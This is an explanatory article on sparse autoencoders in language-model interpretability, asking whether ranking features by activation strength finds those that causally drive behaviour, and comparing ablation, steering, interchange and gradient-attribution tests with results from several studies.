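# Does ranking features by activation strength find the ones that drive a model's behaviour?

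## What is an activation ranking, and what do auditors use it for?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large dictionary. Since 2023, researchers have used SAEs mostly to study language models. An activation ranking lists features by how strongly they activate on a chosen text. Auditors, who check language models for hidden or unwanted behaviour, often start with such a list. They take a conversation in which the model did something worrying and examine the few features that activated most strongly for clues to the cause.

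Activation ranking is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Auditors use it in the hope that the features that fire strongly also influence the model's behaviour. These features may not, since a feature can fire strongly because of a text's topic and still have no effect on what the model writes next.

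### How an SAE splits up a model's activity

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, the vector has 3,584 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret. Researchers usually think that the vector represents more concepts than it has entries, and that each concept corresponds to a direction spanning many entries.

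The purpose of an SAE is to recover those directions. Call the vector $x$. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, an encoder and a decoder do the work:

$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. Multiplying a row by $x$ gives that feature a raw score, and the function $\sigma$ turns most of the scores into zero. What survives is the list of activations $a(x)$. The decoder then multiplies each activation by a fixed vector, the feature's decoder direction $d_i$, and adds up the results:

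$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i$$

Feature $i$ therefore contributes $a_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction, a vector with a fixed direction and a length that varies with the input. How the rest of the model responds to that vector depends on the later layers, which these equations don't include, so a feature's activation alone doesn't determine its influence.

Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most feature activations at zero. The "sparse" in the name refers to the second requirement, which makes the output readable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65%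 of the variance in the model's activity.

Early SAEs used a $\sigma$ that only sets negative scores to zero. Two later variants are now common. The TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and zeroes the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues scaled it to 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives every feature its own threshold and zeroes any score below it. The choice affects rankings a little, because under TopK a feature can drop to zero merely because others on the same token scored higher. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaced TopK with JumpReLU after training, so that each feature could be computed independently of the others.

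### Where a feature gets its label

A trained feature is identified only by a number. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature activates most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20 texts for each feature. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a second language model usually reads the passages and writes the label. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reconstructs the method behind many public labels, in which the labelling model receives each token with its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Using more than five to ten passages seems to add little. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used ten sentences per feature and found that choices in the labelling pipeline were the main source of variance in label scores.

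In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that labels based only on a feature's strongest activations tend to be concise and accurate for those examples but miss other inputs that activate the feature. Labels based on examples sampled evenly across the whole activation range can be too broad to mean much. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score.

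The top feature on an auditor's list for a transcript can be activating well below its own maximum, where its label fits less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activates most strongly on mentions of the bridge, and more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

The second source of labels is the logit lens, which skips the text and works from the decoder direction. A language model ends with a matrix, $W_{\text{unembed}}$, that converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that matrix, after the model's final normalisation step LN, straight to the feature:

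$$\ell(f_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

The tokens with the highest scores are those the feature would promote if its direction reached the output unchanged. They can differ from the tokens that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues compared each feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens with the tokens that activate it most. For one feature in layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2, both lists are mostly forms of "primary". For another, in layer 22, the logit lens gives forms of "hair", and the two lists have no tokens in common.

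The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the last layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, replaces the assumption of a shared direction with an estimate of how a small change at the middle layer alters the output. *Query Lens* extends the logit lens to include effects that pass through later parts of the model. Most labels auditors see still describe the text that activates a feature, which gives no information about what the feature does.

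### Three things called "top activations"

The phrase "top activations" covers three different objects, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean:

- The texts on which one feature fires most. These are its top-activating examples, and they supply the label.
- The features that fire most on one text. This is an activation ranking.
- The features whose activation differs most between two sets of text, or between two models. This is an activation-difference ranking.

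To find top-activating examples, an auditor picks a feature and looks up the texts that activate it most. Both kinds of ranking instead list the features most active on chosen texts, and it is the causal value of these rankings that is in doubt. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a viewer whose page for each feature showed the texts that activate it most. Most of the five doctoral students who tried it also wanted to see every feature active on a given piece of text.

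Templeton and colleagues give a short activation ranking for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". It lists five sensible features, in order: one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Rankings for longer prompts are less useful because features for syntax, punctuation or specific words often take the top places. The researchers therefore kept features that were active on every prompt in a set and inactive on a contrasting set.

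An activation-difference ranking turns that filter into a score. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) takes the differences between a feature's mean activation on one pool of text and its means on two other pools, rescales both differences, and averages them. It then lists the 50 highest-scoring features. The feature with the largest raw difference did not rank first, so the choice of formula affected which feature did.

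An auditor who reads a labelled ranking relies on activation both to choose the features and to name them, and neither step involves the model's output. The list can look coherent and its labels apt because both the selection and the names reflect what the text is about.

### What "strongest" leaves open

A feature has a separate activation on every token, so ranking features on a whole passage requires combining each feature's activations into one number. The usual choices are the maximum over tokens and the mean (or the sum, which gives the same order within a single passage). The maximum favours features that spike once, while the mean favours those that stay active throughout.

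Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, tried both rules on 2,000 chatbot replies. They gave a judge model the labels of the listed features and asked it to pick the matching reply out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the maximum and 87.0% with the sum. But when the researchers read through lists themselves, they found the sum far better at showing a reply's high-level traits. When judge models were asked how completely the labels described a reply, the maximum came out ahead in one comparison and the sum in another. None of these tests measured whether the listed features affected the model's behaviour.

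Auditors also choose which tokens to count, and the first token causes the most trouble. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text, and some features fire on it far more strongly than on any ordinary word. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) documents a feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" whose highest activation, 156.0, occurs only on that marker. If a ranking by maximum activation includes the marker, this feature could rank first for a text about gardening. The paper also reports features that fire on more than 90% of tokens.

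Dropping the first token, an obvious remedy, is not always enough. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the very large values that some models produce at a few positions. They measured how much of the variation in a layer's activity lies along its dominant direction. Excluding the first position reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

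Activation rankings also depend on the layer. Delisle and Tan found that in one model the distortion they describe disappears at the final layer. In Gemma 2, Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of the network mostly mirror the tokens that activate them, while features in the last third line up with the tokens they promote, so an early-layer ranking will tend to describe the input. An auditor also cannot safely pool raw activations from different SAEs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* counted a feature as active if its activation exceeded 0.1 somewhere in the text for one model, but used a threshold of 100 for another. Even within a single SAE, activation values depend on a convention, because halving a feature's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton and colleagues removed this ambiguity by multiplying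 each activation by the length of its decoder direction.

Finally, the length of the list is the number of features an auditor examines, written $n$ below. Authors often call this number $k$, but it is unrelated to the $k$ in a TopK SAE, which fixes how many features can be active on each token.

### The auditor's problem

Anthropic's interpretability team describes its usual procedure in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). The team finds transcripts in which a model behaves in a concerning way, identifies important active features in them, and investigates those. Finding the important ones is hard because even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations, many of them for features the team calls "boring", such as syntax or the particular words that express a decision. Der and colleagues put a figure on it. A conversation of 250 tokens, read at four layers with 128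 active features per token, gives about 128,000 activations. At a minute apiece they would take over 2,000 hours to read. (Their own remedy is to average the model's activity over a whole turn before the SAE sees it.)

Testing every feature also takes a lot of computation. The direct way to learn whether a feature matters is to switch it off and run the model again, which means one run for every active feature at every position. This is practical for a sentence, but for long transcripts researchers generally need a shortlist first. The rule they use to choose that shortlist determines which explanations they will consider.

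How good such a shortlist is comes down to two numbers. Let $L_n$ be the top $n$ features on the list and $C$ the set of features that really do contribute to the behaviour. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L_n \cap C|}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|L_n \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Precision is the share of listed features that are important, and recall is the share of important features that are listed. Lengthening the list can raise recall but never lower it, and it usually lowers precision.

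In one example, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", whose answer is Sacramento. They then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured the effect on that answer. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. If $C$ is the ten features with the largest effect, precision and recall are both 30%. This is still better than chance, because at least 162 features were active and a random ten would on average include fewer than one feature from $C$.

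The features for the Los Angeles Lakers, California and Los Angeles telephone codes were among the five most influential, but ranked 70th, 97th and 162nd by activation. A list of the most active features would have needed at least 162 entries to include all five. Even if that list had included all ten members of $C$, its precision would have been about 6%. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so its percentages should not be treated as typical of other prompts.

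Low precision is easier for an auditor to detect than low recall. An auditor who switches off each listed feature will discover the ones that do nothing, though this wastes some effort. Finding the features missing from the list means testing ones that the ranking gave no reason to test. Some causes cannot appear on any list, because the dictionary has no feature for them. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

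## What makes a feature causally relevant?

Precision and recall both depend on $C$, the set of features that contribute to a behaviour, and only an experiment can determine which features belong to $C$. In the Kobe Bryant example, Templeton and colleagues identified them by setting each feature to zero. They might have found a different ten features if they had instead amplified each one or given it the value it takes on another prompt.

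Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that researchers make about a feature:

- **Association:** the feature's activation tracks a concept or a behaviour. An activation ranking is evidence of this kind.
- **Control:** pushing the feature up or down changes the behaviour.
- **Sufficiency:** the value the feature naturally takes when the behaviour occurs will produce the behaviour on an input that would otherwise lack it.
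- **Use:** the model's own computation depends on the feature, so taking away its natural value weakens the behaviour.

Their main test case is a feature that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). It fires on names that Gemma 2 cannot recall facts about, such as the non-existent basketball player Wilson Brown, and stays off for LeBron James. It might explain abstention, where the model gives no answer because it lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues selected the feature by its association with unknown names, without using abstention in the score. For each feature, they calculated the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names, separately for players, films, cities and songs. They then ranked features by the smallest of these four differences and chose the one that ranked highest.

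Guo, Li and Chen prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) that association data cannot in general determine what an edit to the model would do. Ordinary prompts only show how the output varies across the internal states they produce, and an edit can move the model in a direction those states don't cover. When it does, two models could agree on every observed prompt and still respond to the edit in opposite ways, so no correlation, difference of means or rank test could determine even the sign of the effect. An activation ranking may still do well in practice, but checking whether it does requires an intervention, or at least the gradients that attribution relies on.

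### Ablation

Ablation takes a feature's contribution out of the model's activity and leaves the rest in place. For a feature with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the two common versions are

$$x' = x - a_i\,d_i \quad \text{(zero ablation)}$$

$$x' = x + (\bar{a}_i - a_i)\,d_i \quad \text{(mean ablation)}$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the feature's average activation on some baseline text. If the behaviour weakens, that is evidence of use.

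*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most parts of a model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean slightly more principled. The objection to zero is weaker for SAE features, since most are at zero on most tokens anyway. It still applies to features that fire almost everywhere, because they are seldom at zero.

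Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place different kinds of ablation on a single scale. They studied neurons that help a model judge whether statements are true or false. On this scale, $+1$ is the neuron's own value, $-1$ is its value on the matching statement with the opposite verdict, and $0$ is the midpoint. Zero and mean ablation fall at different points on the scale for different prompts, so two features with the same ablation score may have lost different amounts of signal.

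Still, ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, which is why *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses it to compare SAEs from different training runs. Researchers can also ablate several features together. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that zeroing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task the model learned from examples in the prompt. Zeroing nine other features with similar firing rates and average activation left accuracy at 93.6%, so how strongly the features fired could not explain the drop.

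Ablating a feature can also make a behaviour more likely. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the text "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which the model continued with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Zeroing the feature that a statistical ranking had put first barely changed this probability, although the edit was four times larger than for the feature ranked 23rd. Zeroing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the right answer. They chose this example after their main analysis to illustrate the gap between a feature's rank and its effect. Anyone choosing the features in $C$ has to decide whether to include those that hinder a behaviour.

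The edits above keep the reconstruction error, the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to capture, so ablating features doesn't remove information stored there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, check for this by replacing the activations with their average plus the reconstruction error. If this hurts task performance as much as using the average alone, the dictionary holds the information the task needs.

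### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

If adding a feature to a model's activity vector changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the feature controls that behaviour. The researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$ at which the feature is added. Ferrando and colleagues chose values between 400 and 550, roughly twice the length of the activity vector they were adding to. At that strength, the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question about unknown entities, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player.

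### Interchange and rescue

An interchange test replaces a feature's value with the one the model produced for it on a matched input. Che and Li pair a question about a known entity (the comparison prompt, $c_0$) with a question of the same form about an unknown one (the target prompt, $c_1$). $\bar{Y}_{ij}$ is the average behaviour on prompt $c_i$ when the feature has the value it naturally takes on $c_j$. Without edits, the averages are $\bar{Y}_{00}$ and $\bar{Y}_{11}$, and their difference, $\bar{Y}_{11} - \bar{Y}_{00}$, is the natural contrast.

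Installation writes the target's value into the comparison prompt, which gives $\bar{Y}_{01}$. Removal writes the comparison's value into the target prompt, which gives $\bar{Y}_{10}$. Dividing each effect by the natural contrast yields two fractions:

$$\text{installation} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{01} - \bar{Y}_{00}}{\bar{Y}_{11} - \bar{Y}_{00}}$$

$$\text{removal} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{11} - \bar{Y}_{10}}{\bar{Y}_{11} - \bar{Y}_{00}}$$

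An installation fraction of 1 means the feature's natural value alone reproduces the target's average behaviour, which is evidence that the feature is sufficient for that behaviour. A removal fraction of 1 means removing the feature drops the behaviour all the way to the comparison level, which is evidence that the model uses the feature.

Downstream rescue is a second test of use. The researcher makes an edit in an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour, then restores the feature's natural value while the earlier edit stays active. With $\bar{Y}_U$ for the average behaviour under the upstream edit and $\bar{Y}_{U+R}$ for the average after restoration,

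$$\text{rescue} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{U+R} - \bar{Y}_U}{\bar{Y}_{11} - \bar{Y}_U}$$

Rescue is the share of the upstream damage that restoring the feature undoes. Removal and rescue can each miss a feature that the model uses, so Che and Li take the larger of the two as the measure of how strongly the model uses the feature.

Interchange is more selective than ablation. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping values between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of a model that process the landmark. Ablation would also identify parts that process the language or the kind of statement. However, interchange cannot detect a feature that has the same value on both prompts, even if the behaviour depends heavily on it.

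Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the exact effects of swapping and ablating a component in an idealised model where each component adds to the output score with a fixed weight $\beta_i$. Copying a component's value from input $A$ into input $B$ changes the score by $\beta_i\,(a_i(A) - a_i(B))$. Ablating it on $B$ changes the score by $-\beta_i\, a_i(B)$. Neither effect bounds the other, because the swap depends on how the component's value differs between the two inputs, while the ablation depends only on its value on $B$.

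### Che and Li's audit

Che and Li first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. They added the unknown-entity feature's direction at strength 400, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. The abstention rate rose from 33.0% to 79.0%.

On 400 new questions, they edited only the last token of the name, setting the feature to chosen values. Without edits, the feature's activation on that token had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. Setting it to 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its natural activations, moved abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 117.8, the value reached in the published steering, raised abstention to 49.0%. This is still far below 79%, so much of the published effect probably comes from steering the later tokens as well.

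A null result like this could mean that edits of natural size never do much. To rule that out, Che and Li fitted a separate direction for refusing an instruction and set it to its average value on refused prompts, which raised refusals by 29 points.

They also tested a companion feature that fires on known entities. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name (*Battlefield Play4Free*) than when it used a rare alias (BFP4F). Copying the whole activity vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The useful information was therefore present at that token and layer, but not carried by this feature.

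The interchange tests used 148 matched pairs for Gemma. The researchers ran the same tests on "known–unknown directions", the differences between the model's average activity on unknown and known names, which don't involve an SAE. As a possible positive result, they chose 147 features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. In this task, the model has to prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses".

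| Edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The unknown-entity feature's matched natural values accounted for about 12% of the natural contrast, or 3.4 of 27.7 points. The interval runs from −10% to 34%, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a third of the contrast, but they rule out the feature accounting for most of it.

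The agreement features came close to reproducing both conditions, on nouns that weren't used to select them. Random sets of the same size and firing rate changed the verb scores by at most 0.65 units, against a natural contrast of 7.32. The unknown-entity test edited a single feature at one token, though, while the agreement test edited 147 features at six points in the model. A single agreement feature might well have scored as low as the unknown-entity feature did, so the table doesn't show that models use grammar features and ignore knowledge features.

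The rows for the two known–unknown directions are perhaps the most instructive. In Llama, the direction's natural value is almost enough to produce abstention, yet removing the direction hardly reduces abstention. In Gemma, removing the direction does reduce abstention, but its natural value is not enough to produce it. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would draw opposite conclusions about the two directions, even though they have the same meaning.

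The results also depend on how researchers set a feature's value. For the agreement features, Che and Li normally added the decoder directions, scaled by the change they wanted. They also tried searching for an edit that would make the SAE's encoder output exactly the requested activations. The second method matched those activations far more closely but reproduced less of the behaviour. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the activity vector as input, and two edits that produce similar encoder outputs can change that vector differently.

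The location of the edit matters at least as much. Setting the refusal direction to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while deleting it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. This helps reconcile the audit with an earlier result from Ferrando and colleagues. Refusals dropped sharply when they altered Gemma's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. That direction may well affect abstention somewhere in the model, even if the feature's value at the name's last token has little effect.

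### Why ablation can understate a feature

Suppose a model abstains whenever two features' activations add up to more than 3. Both are at 4 on a prompt where it abstains and at 1 on a prompt where it answers. Zeroing either feature on the first prompt leaves a total of 4, so the model still abstains and neither feature appears to matter under ablation. But setting either feature to 4 on the second prompt brings the total to 5, which makes the model abstain there too. Khemais proves that, for any number of components from two upwards, there are cases where swapping in any one component's value from the other prompt flips the decision but ablating any one component does not.

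Such redundancy is likely in SAEs because training often splits one concept across several features. It also occurs across tokens, so a model can still read information from one position after an edit has deleted it from another.

Later layers can also offset the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time (attention layers move information between tokens) and found that another layer made up for part of the missing effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put that compensation at about 70%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same compensation across ordinary training text, even when only single attention heads were ablated. Because the amount varied from head to head, an ablation ranking can put features in the wrong order as well as scoring them all too low.

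Researchers disagree about what compensation is. Ahmad and colleagues argue that, in the models they studied, certain later neurons always oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. The more common view is that a backup becomes active when the main component fails. Such a backup would stay inactive until the signal fell below some level, but 68 of the 81 components they studied responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. If they are right, a small ablation effect is a fair measure of a component's net contribution, though it still understates what the component adds directly.

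*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to find hidden backups. It ablates a candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a primary set $S$ of components, and scores the growth in its effect:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here $z$ is the model's output scores with the named components removed, $z_0$ is the intact model's output, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. A dormant backup scores high, while an irrelevant component scores near zero. But the researcher must already know $S$ to use this measure, and an auditor with only an activation ranking doesn't know it.

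### Why steering can overstate a feature

These problems led Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) to give up on ablation in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma 3 4B represents its default assistant, the personas it plays and the characters in its stories. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they already knew it was tied to. They used steering instead, which adds a signal and so still works when other features carry the same information. They added or subtracted each decoder direction at twice the feature's highest recorded activation, on every token, and had a judge model describe what changed. A feature passed if the effect appeared in at least 10 of the 12 outputs in at least two of six groups.

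Danilov and colleagues then put random directions of comparable size through the same procedure. They tested 50 per layer, and 72% passed at the early layer, 60% at the middle layer and 40% at the late layer, so we can infer little about a feature from the fact that it passed. The kind of effect was more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no consistent effect across the groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected features. None of the random directions that passed made a persona act like the assistant. The researchers accept that their edits take the model outside its normal range, and they base their claims on what the effects were and how reliably they appeared.

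An effective edit can be far outside the model's normal range. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested steering vectors built by averaging the model's activity over examples of a task. The two tasks were changing verbs to the past tense, in Qwen, and translating English into Spanish, in Llama. The vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying the model's own task activity into every remaining layer, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change at the point of the edit. Shortened to natural length, they produced about 1% and 2% of that effect. Shih and colleagues had picked settings where steering was strong, so the figures describe only successful steering.

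The same researchers found a case where an edit did change what the model was computing. They trained a model to solve a puzzle by writing down the state after each move, then altered its internal record of one state without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. If the edit had only steered the model towards an answer, the result would not have changed with the move.

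*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. The theorem covers harmless nudges as well as enormous ones, so an unnatural state is not necessarily a problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes departures from natural activity in directions that later layers ignore from those that activate pathways dormant in normal use. An auditor would need to tell the two apart, but the paper offers no general method for doing so. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives one reason such a method is hard to build: in a real network, nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

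Setting a feature to a value it often takes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the vector as a whole may still be one the model never produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how a swap between two inputs can succeed through a direction the model does not normally use. Che and Li think their edits are less prone to this problem because they change the vectors passed between layers rather than the inner workings of a layer. A sensible minimum is to measure how far an edit moves the vector, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does. Its edits changed the length of the activity vector by no more than 10%, which is within the normal variation between inputs.

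### One ranking, several scores

An activation ranking's precision depends on which test defines $C$, the set of causally relevant features. For example, a ranking that contains only the unknown-entity feature has a precision of 1 if $C$ contains the features that raise abstention when steered at strength 400, but a precision of 0 if $C$ contains the features that carry at least half of the natural contrast on installation.

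The 30% precision on the Kobe Bryant prompt is therefore measured against the results of zero-ablating one feature at a time. This method would have excluded from $C$ any feature with a good enough substitute elsewhere in the model, and a ranking that included it would have had lower precision.

The best way to rank features depends on what an auditor wants to know. Steering directly measures how well a feature controls behaviour, which matters when choosing one to suppress or amplify in a deployed model. To explain a model's behaviour in a particular transcript, an auditor needs evidence that the model used the feature there. That evidence comes from removing or restoring the feature, using activation values the model actually reaches. Anyone who scores a ranking has to state which test they used, which tokens and layers they edited, and what values they wrote there.

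## Why can a strongly active feature have little effect?

A feature's effect on a behaviour depends on how strongly the feature activates and how strongly the rest of the model responds to the direction it adds. Ranking by activation accounts only for activation strength. If the response varies a lot from feature to feature, the ranking can put features in the wrong order even when every activation is correct.

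### Activation times sensitivity

Let $F(x)$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the score the model gives to one particular answer, as a function of the activity vector $x$. Mean ablation moves feature $i$ from its activation $a_i$ to a baseline $\bar{a}_i$. The feature's effect is the amount by which $F$ then falls:

$$E_i = F(x) - F\big(x - (a_i - \bar{a}_i)\,d_i\big)$$

Attribution avoids rerunning the model for every feature by treating $F$ as a straight line near $x$ (a first-order Taylor expansion). The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the rate at which $F$ rises with each entry of $x$, so its dot product with $d_i$ is the rate at which $F$ rises along the feature's decoder direction. Call that rate the feature's sensitivity, $g_i$. Then

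$$E_i \approx (a_i - \bar{a}_i)\,g_i, \qquad g_i = d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

One backward pass through the model yields the gradient, and with it an estimate for every feature in the dictionary.

If the baseline is zero, removing a feature with activation 12 and sensitivity 0.01 lowers $F$ by about 0.12. Removing one with activation 2 and sensitivity 0.4 lowers $F$ by about 0.8. Ranking by activation puts the first feature above the second, although the second has nearly seven times the effect.

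Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, apply this estimate at OpenAI, typically with a dictionary of 2 million features. They work with the log-loss $L$, which falls as a given completion becomes more probable. In place of the SAE's activation they use the projection of the activity vector onto the decoder direction:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t} L)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

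Here $t$ is a token of the prompt and $\bar{x}$ is the model's average activity over many prompts. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the projection went back to its average. The projection can differ from $a_i$ because it also includes anything that other features with similar directions have added. The method averages the score over the prompt's tokens, then subtracts the same average for a completion that lacks the behaviour. The subtraction removes much of what the two completions have in common.

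Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a feature with a large gradient could cause the completion if it were active, but it may be inactive on the given prompt. A large attribution also requires the feature to be active. They therefore recommend computing attribution on completions that the model itself produced.

Unlike activations, attributions can cancel out when combined across tokens, because sensitivity can be negative. A feature that raises $F$ by 0.5 at one token and lowers it by 0.5 at another has an average attribution of zero. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) ranks the features of image models by the sum of $|a_i g_i|$ over image patches, so that opposite contributions can't cancel. This finds features that have a large effect at some patches, but it also includes some whose net effect is zero.

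Averaging over prompts can mislead too. With a zero baseline, Guo and colleagues show that a feature's average attribution splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i g_i] = \mathbb{E}[a_i]\,\mathbb{E}[g_i] + \operatorname{cov}(a_i, g_i)$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the model's sensitivity to it is 0.5 on the prompts where it fires and zero elsewhere. Its mean activation is 1 and its mean sensitivity is 0.05, so the product of the means is 0.05. Its true average effect is 0.5, ten times larger, because activation and sensitivity covary. Features that rarely fire are the most prone to this discrepancy. For a substantial share of the features that Guo and colleagues examined, the covariance was larger than the product of the means, so knowing each feature's average sensitivity would not have been enough to correct a ranking by average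 activation.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The straight-line estimate assumes that sensitivity stays roughly constant as the feature moves from its activation to its baseline. This assumption fails when the output saturates. Let $F = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose one feature contributes 8 to $z$ and everything else contributes −2, so that $z = 6$ and $F = 0.998$. The slope there is only 0.0025, so the estimated effect is $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$. Removing the feature lowers $z$ to −2 and $F$ to 0.12, a fall of 0.88. The estimate is more than forty times too small, and an auditor who relied on it would dismiss the feature that produced the behaviour.

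Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the sensitivity over the whole path from baseline to activation:

$$E_i = (a_i - \bar{a}_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(\bar{a}_i + s\,(a_i - \bar{a}_i)\big)\,ds$$

The equation is exact when only one feature changes. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at several points along the path, which requires several passes instead of one.

Saturation is common in attention layers, which convert scores into weights between 0 and 1. *AtP* (2024) proposes recomputing those weights exactly and using the straight-line approximation only for the rest of the model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a method for large models that takes less compute. It estimates every component's effect with one gradient, flags the components whose estimates look unreliable, and applies a second-order correction only to those. The normalisation steps between layers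 were also suspected of causing errors, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that attribution was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 without them.

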